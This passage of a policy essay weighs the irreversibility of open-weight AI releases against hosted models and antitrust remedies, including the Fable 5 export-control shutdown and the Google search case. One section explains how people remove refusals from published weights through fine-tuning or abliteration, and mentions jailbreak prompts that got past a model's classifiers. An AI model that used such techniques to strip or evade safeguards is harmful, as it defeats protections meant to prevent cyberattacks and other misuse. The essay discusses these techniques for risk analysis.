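Microsoft's next attempt to withdraw a model followed actual misuse. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long recordings with several speakers. Eleven days later Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. It also deleted the largest version from Hugging Face. Users had already backed up both, and a third-party collection, *vibevoice-models*, still includes the large version. Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a work, so it could hardly send the kind of copyright notice that Meta had sent over LLaMA. The user behind *Mage-Flow* relies on the same licence to offer an unmodified copy of a Microsoft image model that has since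 disappeared from Microsoft's own page.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two hosted models that share an underlying model, in June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report.

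| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access. Anthropic switches both models off for everyone. |
| 13 June | The Chinese company Z.ai offers its new model, GLM-5.2, to paying subscribers. |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2. |
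| 23 June | Legion, an American customer of Anthropic, sues the US government. |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide. |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quoted the next day. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

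Customers lost access to Fable 5 three days after it went on sale and did not get it back for almost three weeks. The British member of parliament Alistair Carns, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, said those affected included British researchers studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it.

Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. Legion, which builds tools for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers who work from Canada, called its harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It argued that a company in such a fast-moving field cannot regain ground lost while a model is unavailable, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion was suing, so it had an obvious reason to stress the damage. Forrester's *Total Recall*,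 an analysis for business customers, considers substantial harm to companies unlikely, because most had not yet built anything important on such a new model. By that reasoning, the same order would cost much more a year after a release.

The withdrawal allowed Anthropic to repair Fable 5's safeguards with a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, every customer got the new classifier, whether they wanted it or not. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

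It is less clear that the repair required withdrawing the model. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On this evidence, Fable 5 added almost no risk through that weakness. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

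### Was GLM-5.2 a substitute?

Z.ai released its new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers a day after the order and let anyone download it three days later. The order cannot have prompted Z.ai to build the model, since developing one like it takes much longer than a day. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights in a 1.51-terabyte file, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). It ranked second to Fable 5 on one public leaderboard for web development.

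For attackers, GLM-5.2 was a weaker replacement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, tested the model after its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time but about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. One test scores how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 reached 21 percent of the maximum score, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

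So the abilities described in Amazon's report remained available to everyone, but the strongest hacking abilities did not. Most customers also had a closer substitute for Fable 5 than GLM-5.2, since Anthropic never withdrew Opus 4.8. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that on a test of producing spreadsheets, memos and presentations, Fable 5 scored 1,587 points, Opus 4.8 1,356 and GLM-5.2 1,266.

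If the Commerce Department had also wanted to withdraw GLM-5.2, that would have been much harder. A day after Z.ai published the weights, nine companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggests that legal requests may control large models somewhat better than small ones, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. American officials could probably have stopped American data centres from offering GLM-5.2. Many ordinary users would then have lost access, because they don't own machines that can run a 1.51-terabyte file, but a foreign government or criminal group with its own computers could still have run the model.

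### Who can switch a hosted model off

The June order shows that a company can reverse a hosted release within hours, and that few people can make this happen. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to one company, and paying customers worldwide lost access to its product.

In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, but in June it treated access to a hosted model as one. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department such authority. The licence requirement covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes growing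 concern among developers and customers about how readily the government might intervene again.

The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that outsiders could not tell why the department had singled out Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. On 26 June another American developer, at the government's request, limited its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a temporary step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Anthropic now wants Congress or regulators to write rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Such rules would make the power more predictable but would not spread it more widely.

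Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut off access. In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, Birchall (2026), who interviewed Warner, reports that Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers and that Europe has few credible alternatives to American models. Warner links this weakness to the tendency of technology markets to produce a few winners. Another British member of parliament, Tom Tugendhat, concluded that "sovereignty is more about code than cannons".

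This complicates the asymmetry argument, which counts the ability to withdraw a model as an advantage of hosting. That ability is an advantage if whoever holds it uses it well, but it is a danger to a hospital in Manchester that relies on a hosted model. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would remove the danger, because no foreign official could disable that copy, for the same reason that Microsoft couldn't delete other people's copies of VibeVoice.

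The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, but no court or regulator corrected it, so its short length seems to be weak evidence that people can correct an abuse of concentrated power. Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the Commerce Department lifted the controls after negotiating with Anthropic. The officials who had imposed the restriction also decided when it ended, and customers had no part in either decision. A government that wanted to keep the restriction could have drawn out the lawsuit for much longer.

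### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call a weight release irreversible may mean that the file will stay in circulation, that nobody can repair the harm it does, or that the developer has lost control over how the model changes. These often, but not always, occur together.

There is strong evidence that developers cannot take back the weights file of a popular model once they publish it. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours and deleted VibeVoice within two weeks, but failed to remove either from the internet. A developer with a popular model should assume that it cannot correct a mistake after publication, even on the same day.

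Published weights need not do permanent harm, even if they remain available permanently. Anyone can still find LLaMA, but a criminal who wants help from an AI model today has no reason to choose it when far better ones are free. A model becomes less dangerous as newer ones overtake it and people adapt their defences.

A hosted model can cause permanent harm even though its developer can withdraw it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 but couldn't take back the answers it had given during its first three days. If a user had obtained working instructions for a weapon, the withdrawal would have come too late. Rivals can also keep a hosted model's answers and use them to train their own models, which is called distillation. Hosting therefore limits how much harm accumulates after someone notices a problem, but does little about a single disastrous answer.

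**Control over changes.** After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter the model, including to make it more capable. Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In February 2025 researchers released about a thousand worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, few enough that people could cheaply train an older model on them to reason at length before answering. Meta could hardly have tested for that ability seven months earlier, so this is an example of the capability overhang that worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

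Programmers can also store each weight with fewer digits, a technique called quantisation, so that the model fits on cheaper machines. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at half the usual precision and closely reproduced Z.ai's published results. Software such as llama.cpp has also made it easier to run models at home, so a model that only companies could use at its release may later run on equipment that many more people can afford.

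Whether a published model becomes more or less dangerous over time depends on which of these effects is stronger. Suppose a model does 1 unit of harm in its first month. Let d be the share by which defences and newer models reduce the monthly harm, and g the share by which modification and cheaper running increase it. If d is larger than g, the total harm over the life of the file is

1 ÷ (d − g).

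With d at 10 percent a month and g at zero, the total is 10 units. If g is 5 percent, the total doubles to 20, and at 9 percent it reaches 100. While g exceeds d, the harm grows every month. A host who withdraws the model after the first month limits the total to 1 unit in all these cases, as long as no equivalent model is available elsewhere.

These figures are invented, but the formula shows why two people can agree that a file is permanent and still disagree widely about the harm. Someone who expects defences to improve rapidly will expect a published model to become harmless fairly soon. This is plausible for phishing or for flaws that programmers can patch. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, where, as Amodei argues, defenders may need years, and where an attacker may need the model's help only once. In that case the first month could account for most of the harm, and even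 a host would gain little from being able to withdraw the model later.

### How long safeguards last in published weights

A developer could worry less about losing control of a published model if its safeguards survived modification. At present they mostly don't.

The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse certain requests, and the host also runs classifiers and monitoring systems on its own computers. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those classifiers and monitoring systems, and can then remove the refusals by fine-tuning or abliteration. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a small number of new examples, here examples of answering instead of refusing. Abliteration means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it, without further training.

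Both are cheap enough to have become routine. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate the problem in a newer model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten practical exploit-development tasks without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. These tests cover only what people can obtain through prompts, and CAISI warns that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can circumvent its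 safeguards altogether. The results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people can misuse it.

The NTIA notes that users can sometimes remove a hosted model's protections too, through the fine-tuning services that companies sell, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. But a company can update a hosted model's safeguards for every user, as Anthropic did by adding a new classifier after Amazon's discovery. If Z.ai publishes a safer GLM, it cannot make anyone switch to it.

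Researchers are trying to build protection that lasts. Some design tamper-resistant models, meant to resist harmful retraining. Others work on unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Petropoulos and colleagues report the common criticisms that these methods also weaken useful abilities and that determined people can still get around them, but they consider it far too early to dismiss either approach. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims to keep selected knowledge in a separable part of the model. If that works reliably, a developer could offer the full model to vetted users and publish a version without the dangerous part.

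Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model is more promising than training the model to refuse, because a downloader can unlock an ability that a model hides but has to rebuild one that it lacks. The protection would depend on how much data, skill and computing power the rebuilding takes. A state laboratory could probably manage it, while an amateur might not. Specialists disagree about openness but agree that much work is left. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by Seger and Hendrycks, who have both argued against publishing the most dangerous models, and Bommasani, who with Kapoor has asked for better evidence that open models add risk.

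Dangerous abilities are also likely to be easier to separate from useful ones in some fields than in others. Few users need a model that knows how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer could leave that knowledge out without making the model much less useful. In software, however, finding a flaw takes much the same skill as repairing it, and Anthropic's new classifier already blocks some harmless debugging. A published model without any ability to attack software would probably be bad at programming, and programming is the main thing many people want an open model for.

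## Undoing a monopoly: the Google search case and its predecessors

Developers who withhold weights because a release can't be recalled are counting on someone to undo any market concentration that follows. In the United States, that job falls first to the courts. *United States v. Google*, an internet search case that began in 2020 and is still ongoing, is the fullest recent record of how they do it.

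### How Google kept its position

Google won its lead in search largely by building the best search engine, which is legal. The government sued over how it had kept that lead. Phones and web browsers come with a default search engine, and few people change it. Google shared its advertising revenue with the companies that choose the default, on condition that they preset no other engine. It began paying Apple for exclusivity in 2005, when it feared that Apple might turn to Yahoo. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose another default and still receive the money, and Google refused.

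By 2021 these payments came to $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all of Google's other search costs, according to trial court findings cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). About half of American searches went through the contracts, and another fifth through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves.

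The contracts also deprived rivals of data. A search engine improves with data on what people type and click, so the one with the most users improves fastest. Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect the user data that Google gathered in 13 months. Better results brought Google more users and more advertising money, which paid for the next round of contracts. A start-up called Neeva built its own index of the web and could answer 60 percent of queries on its own, but it could not get a default placement and closed within four years. Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, and to nearly 95 percent on phones.

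### Five years to a judgment

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta heard the evidence in the autumn of 2023 and ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results. He held a second hearing on remedies in the spring of 2025, announced his decision on 2 September and entered the final judgment on 5 December.

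In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of September, Mehta ordered Google to

- stop making exclusive contracts for its search engine, its browser and its AI assistants, and let partners reconsider their defaults every year,
- give qualified competitors some of the data it collects from users and a one-time copy of parts of its search index, and
- supply those competitors with search results and advertisements while they build systems of their own.

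The orders last six years, and a technical committee helps the government to enforce them.

Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. About a fifth of American searches go through the browser, and the government's own economist estimated that a sale would move only a 7 percent share from Google to its rivals. Mehta relied on a rule from the 2001 Microsoft case. A court may forbid illegal conduct if it can reasonably infer that the conduct helped preserve a monopoly, but it needs clearer evidence of a significant causal link before breaking up a company. Google's contracts had helped preserve its dominance, but so had its quality and investment. After two trials, Mehta could not find that the illegal contracts explained enough of that dominance to justify a sale. He also doubted that Chrome would work well without Google's infrastructure, and noted that over 80 percent of its users live outside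 the United States, while the case concerned the American market.

That rule makes it harder to correct a monopoly late. To measure what the contracts had done, Mehta would have had to work out how search would have developed over more than ten years without them. Google's own economist conceded that nobody could do this precisely. Judges resolve some of the doubt against the company that broke the law, but a break-up requires stronger proof, and that proof gets harder to find as the monopoly ages.

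Mehta also refused to ban Google's payments for default placement, even though he accepted that a ban might open the market. He reasoned that Apple and the phone makers would probably keep Google at first, because their customers prefer it. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars, which it could spend on widening its lead. Its partners would lose income, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared it might go out of business. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if his other orders did not restore competition.

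### How chatbots changed the reasoning

"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, referring to generative AI. No witness at the 2023 trial had testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines, but chatbots were central to the first witness's testimony at the 2025 hearing.

Mehta had mixed evidence on whether AI was weakening Google's dominance of search. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT was answering about 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for Google's Gemini app. An Apple executive testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years. But Google's American search volume had grown by 1.5 to 2 percent since the company added AI summaries to its results, and Bing, which had also added AI, had gained no market share that Mehta knew of. He concluded that AI had improved search but had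 not yet changed which company dominated it.

Because Google might repeat its conduct in the AI market, the judge extended the ban on exclusive contracts to its AI products and let AI companies qualify for its data. He thought it safer to let Google keep paying for default search placement, because investors were putting so much money into companies that might outbid it. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) credits AI with sparing Google the harshest remedies. That is fair for the payments, but he rejected the Chrome sale mainly for lack of proof and because he feared it would damage the product.

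In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment, the court settled who may receive the data. Applicants must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to compete. The government wanted to investigate recipients only when something looked wrong, but Mehta made them requalify every year, because by the time anyone noticed misuse "it may be too late". The asymmetry argument calls for the same caution with weights, since Google cannot recall data that a rival has already misused.

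### Where the case stands

Google appealed in January 2026, and on 22 May it asked the appeals court to reverse the whole decision, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The Justice Department and the states also appealed. They no longer seek a sale of Chrome and ask only for the ban on Google paying to be the default. They argue that, under a 1961 Supreme Court decision, a judge must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may consider hardship to third parties only when choosing between remedies that would work. The department warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress AI rivals before they become established. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From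 Paying To Be Default*.

The remedies have started slowly. In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend the data-sharing order but said Google could ask again once a competitor was lined up for access, Perlman (2026) reported in *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*. That suggests no competitor was ready to receive data five months after the judgment. Google has since complained that enforcers are demanding more than the judge intended. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027, and the losing side can then ask the Supreme Court to review it.

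### Three other cases

| Case | Time taken | Remedy | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T (telephones) | Government sued in 1974; break-up in 1984 | Separation of local telephone companies from the rest | Strong in long-distance calls, weak in local ones |
| Microsoft (operating systems) | Government sued in 1998; appeals court overturned the break-up order in 2001; settlement took effect in 2002 | Limits on contracts; duty to share technical information | Windows kept its lead on PCs; rivals gained in browsers, for disputed reasons |
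| Meta (social networks) | Government sued in 2020 and lost in November 2025 | None | Rivals such as TikTok had already grown |
| Google (search) | Government sued in 2020; judgment in December 2025; appeals continue | Ban on exclusive contracts; data sharing | Too early to tell |

AT&T is the only case in the table that supporters of break-ups can count as a success. The company owned most of the country's local telephone lines, and the government accused it of using them to obstruct rivals in long-distance calls and equipment. In January 1982, before the judge had decided the case, AT&T agreed to a break-up. Its local operations became seven independent companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue then fell from about 90 percent to less than half in about twelve years.

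But this was the government's second attempt. It had sued in 1949 and settled in 1956 on terms that left the telephone monopoly intact, so 35 years passed between the first complaint and the break-up. The company was also easier to divide than Google would be, because its local businesses were already separate corporations. The remedy did not last, because by the end of 2006 mergers had reunited four of the seven regional companies with the old AT&T under the AT&T name.

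In the Microsoft case, the government showed that the company had blocked distribution of Netscape's browser and the Java programming technology, both of which might have made it easier for people to do without Windows. The trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. In 2001 the appeals court upheld the central finding of illegality but threw out the break-up, because the judge had held no hearing on remedies and had not explained his order properly. The case ended in a settlement that required Microsoft, among other things, to license the technical rules that Windows computers use to communicate with servers. Microsoft took so long to write usable documentation of these rules that the court extended parts of the settlement from 2007 to 2011.

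Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, lost most of its users to Firefox and Chrome during those years, and phones made Windows less important. Some observers credit the lawsuit with making Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google. They may be right, but the same changes might have happened without the lawsuit. The move to phones did not weaken Google's dominance in search, since its share is higher on phones than on computers.

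The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. By the time the judge ruled, people were spending much of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching videos from strangers. He found that TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta for that time and that the FTC had not proved that Meta currently had a monopoly. The five years in court helped Meta, but they also gave new competitors time to arrive, so an optimist can argue that the market corrected itself without a court order.

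American enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts so far to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the most recent case, a Virginia judge ordered Google to open up its technology for placing advertisements on websites but let the company keep it. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Did the remedies work?

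The best evidence comes from AT&T, because its two settlements let economists compare a duty to share with a break-up. The 1956 settlement required the company to license its existing patents without charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but had no effect within the industry, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American telecommunications patenting rose by 19 percent after the 1984 break-up, and that companies unconnected to the old monopoly drove the increase.

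The two studies point to a possible weakness in the Google judgment. Mehta ordered Google to share data and banned exclusive deals, but he left in place the payments that give partners a reason to choose Google. If sharing works only when newcomers can reach customers, as in 1956, then the payments matter more than the data.

Evidence from search itself points the same way. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. A third of the people paid to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards. The paper also estimates that giving Microsoft Google's click and query data would improve Bing's results but change market shares only modestly. Both sides can use the study. Mehta cited its prediction that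 making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share substantially but leave many users with an engine they like less.

Other economists doubt that antitrust remedies achieve much. Crandall and Winston (2003), in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, reviewed famous monopoly cases and found little evidence that consumers had gained. They accepted that long-distance calling became competitive after 1984 but argued that regulators could have achieved this without a break-up by requiring local companies to connect every carrier on equal terms. The objection is reasonable, though regulators had supervised AT&T for decades without fully opening the market. Crandall signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports Google in the appeal, while Schnitzer signed the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology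 Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the government.

### Easterbrook's asymmetry

Antitrust lawyers have their own version of the asymmetry argument. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, set it out in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). Courts can mistakenly permit a harmful business practice or condemn a useful one. Easterbrook argued that the damage from permitting a harmful practice shrinks with time, because high prices attract competitors. "Monopoly is self-destructive," he wrote. If courts condemn a useful practice, however, every company has to avoid it from then on, and no market force will remove the precedent. He concluded that judges who are unsure should lean towards leaving companies alone, though he admitted that competition might take a long time to correct a monopoly and that society would bear losses meanwhile.

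The reasoning became influential. In *Trinko*, a 2004 case about telephone networks, the Supreme Court cited the harm done by wrongly condemning companies as a reason not to expand monopoly law.

In a detailed reply, *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis* (2015), Jonathan Baker, a former chief economist of the FTC, argues that Easterbrook's followers overstate how often courts condemn harmless conduct and understate how often they excuse harmful conduct. For example, they assume that new competitors will reliably correct a monopoly, when a dominant company can often keep them out. Bad precedents can also be overturned. In 1977 the Supreme Court reversed a ban on certain sales restrictions that it had imposed only ten years earlier. But its strict rule against manufacturers' minimum retail prices lasted from 1911 to 2007, so Easterbrook's worry has some basis.

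In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, disputed the idea that high prices can be relied on to attract new competitors. She argued that a platform may keep prices low for years to gain users, while rivals come to depend on its infrastructure and it learns from their data. Newcomers then see no high prices that would suggest an opportunity. Similarly, a committee convened by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center found in 2019 that digital markets tend to tip towards one winner, because a company's size, data and number of users reinforce each other. It recommended that courts worry more about wrongly excusing dominant companies, and that Congress create a specialist regulator.

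The Google case supports the critics on this point. Google raised advertising prices, often by 5 to 15 percent at a time, and its profits were well known. Those profits should have attracted competitors, but investors treated search as a "no fly zone" because a newcomer could not reach enough users to learn from them. Google used its profits to pay for the contracts that kept competitors out. Easterbrook's defenders can answer that ChatGPT eventually arrived and unsettled Google more than any judge has.

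### What a reversible harm costs

Calling a harm reversible says nothing about its size. Three quantities determine that:

cost = L × T + U.

L is the yearly loss while the concentration lasts, T is the number of years until competition returns, and U is the permanent loss, such as the products Neeva would have built.

Suppose a concentrated market would cause society to lose 5 units a year for 30 years if left alone, or 150 units in total. If competition returns after 10 years but a further 15 units are permanently lost, the total loss is 5 × 10 + 15 = 65 units, so society avoids 57 percent of the 150-unit loss. If competition takes 20 years to return, the total loss is 115 units and society avoids only 23 percent.

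Misuse might cause an equally large harm, of which society could repair 30 percent, as in the earlier example. If correction comes after 10 years, holding back the weights is better as long as the delay itself loses less than 40 units. If it comes after 20 years, publishing is better even if the delay loses nothing. With no loss from delay, the two options break even at 18 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether a harm counts as correctable depends on how quickly it can be corrected.

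In practice, T includes the years before anyone sues, the time in court and the years a remedy needs to work. Google first paid Apple for exclusivity in 2005, and the government sued 15 years later. The lawsuit took five years to reach a judgment, and the remedies run for six more. Even counting only from around 2010, because Mehta described "more than a decade" of illegal contracts, about 16 years have already passed.

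A long T need not be ruinous if L is small. Google search is free and works well, and Allcott and colleagues estimated that users would gain only about $6 each a year if they understood the alternatives and could switch without trouble. That figure leaves out higher advertising prices and the search engines nobody built, but it suggests that much of the harm from this monopoly lies in U, which economists can hardly measure. Mehta quotes an antitrust treatise: "Once the challenged events have occurred, the alternative reality can never be re-created." Concentration in AI could have a far larger L if the dominant firms controlled more than a market.

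### Who would do the correcting

Easterbrook trusted competitors to correct monopolies because he distrusted judges, but the usual argument for withholding weights depends on judges to correct them. Anyone who shares his view of courts should not count on antitrust to repair the effects of withholding weights. Those who accept Baker's and Khan's view of markets have little to rely on besides courts and legislators.

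Courts can act only against illegal conduct, and this limits them more than slowness does. American law does not forbid a monopoly that comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", in the words of a 1966 Supreme Court decision. A company also usually has no duty to help its rivals. Mehta rejected one of the states' claims against Google partly because Google had no duty to deal with Microsoft. By the same reasoning, a developer that only keeps its weights private would normally break no antitrust law. If a few firms came to dominate AI because they all declined to publish, a judge might have nothing to remedy. Congress could still regulate them, and the firms could still decide to publish.

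New entrants have a better record against social networks than against search engines, and withholding weights may make it harder for them to compete. Perplexity, one of the AI companies whose growth encouraged Mehta to rely on market forces, did not train its own foundation model. It further trained models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, both of which had published their weights. If those developers had waited, Perplexity would not have had those models to build on. A developer who withholds weights because it expects newcomers to keep the market open therefore takes away some of what they need to enter it.

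New technology has done the most to weaken old monopolies, but nobody can control when it arrives, and the incumbent may own it. The Justice Department dropped its 13-year-old case against IBM in January 1982, the same day it settled with AT&T, and smaller computers later eroded IBM's position. Google faced a similar threat from chatbots, but it had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and could offer its own AI to its existing users.

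Mehta's data-sharing order also suggests a way to spread a capability among competitors without publishing it. If a dominant AI developer broke the law, a court could order it to license its weights to a few vetted competitors, with security checks and yearly renewal. The LLaMA leak of 2023 shows, however, how easily one recipient could make the weights public.

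## Concentration among AI developers, and whether it could become permanent

No AI developer dominates its market the way Google dominates search. Several companies sell leading models, and the lead has changed hands. But three of them receive most of what businesses spend on access to models, and some of their advantages may grow over time.

### What the market shares measure

*The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models through programming interfaces in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Together these shares make up the often quoted figure of 88 percent. The publisher, Menlo Ventures, is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo asked 495 AI decision-makers at American companies how much of their AI work ran on each model, weighted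 the answers by the size of each company's use, and checked the result against published finances.

Another venture capital firm, a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, ranks the companies differently. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI first, with about 56 percent of companies' spending. The two surveys may not count the same things, but each ranks a company its own firm has invested in first. The same three companies lead in both.

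Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. The three largest shares in Menlo's data give 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Google's 90 percent share of search would give 8,100 on its own. By this measure the market for business AI is concentrated, though much less so than search.

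Market shares look different when measured by text processed instead of money spent. Chinese models, the most successful of which are open-weight, processed over half of the world's tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in February 2026, according to a Chinese business newspaper cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. In Menlo's survey, they had 1 percent of American corporate use. Both figures can be roughly right, because cheap models can process a lot of text for little money and large American companies are wary of Chinese models. Neither figure is complete, because nobody sees what companies run on their own machines.

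### What competition authorities have done

Regulators have looked mostly at deals between AI developers and the large cloud companies. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue and rights to be consulted, and the developers had promised to spend much of the invested money on their partners' computers. The staff warned that such deals could make computing power scarcer for other developers, make it harder for a developer to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical information. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In a July 2024 note, FTC staff had written that open-weight models could lower costs and widen choice.

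In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It then reviewed several of them individually and decided that it had no power to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In March 2025, about fifteen months after it began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it reached the same conclusion about that deal, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not since moved to full control. The CMA did have the power to review Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, but it cleared the deal. The European Commission also found that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

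None of these merger reviews led to an order against an AI developer. Merger law covers cases where one company takes control of another, but the dependence that FTC staff described came from contracts for money and computing power. The European Commission has since taken a more familiar approach, opening an investigation in December 2025 into whether Meta was unlawfully keeping rival chatbots off WhatsApp. That case concerns an old monopoly extending into AI, which Judge Mehta also feared from Google. Competition law handles that problem better than it handles a lead that a developer earned by building the best model.

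### How a lead could last

Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, suggest that the most expensive AI models cost more to train each year, but that matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the largest would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. But *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match a billion-dollar model a year later for about 350 million dollars, even if chips got no cheaper.

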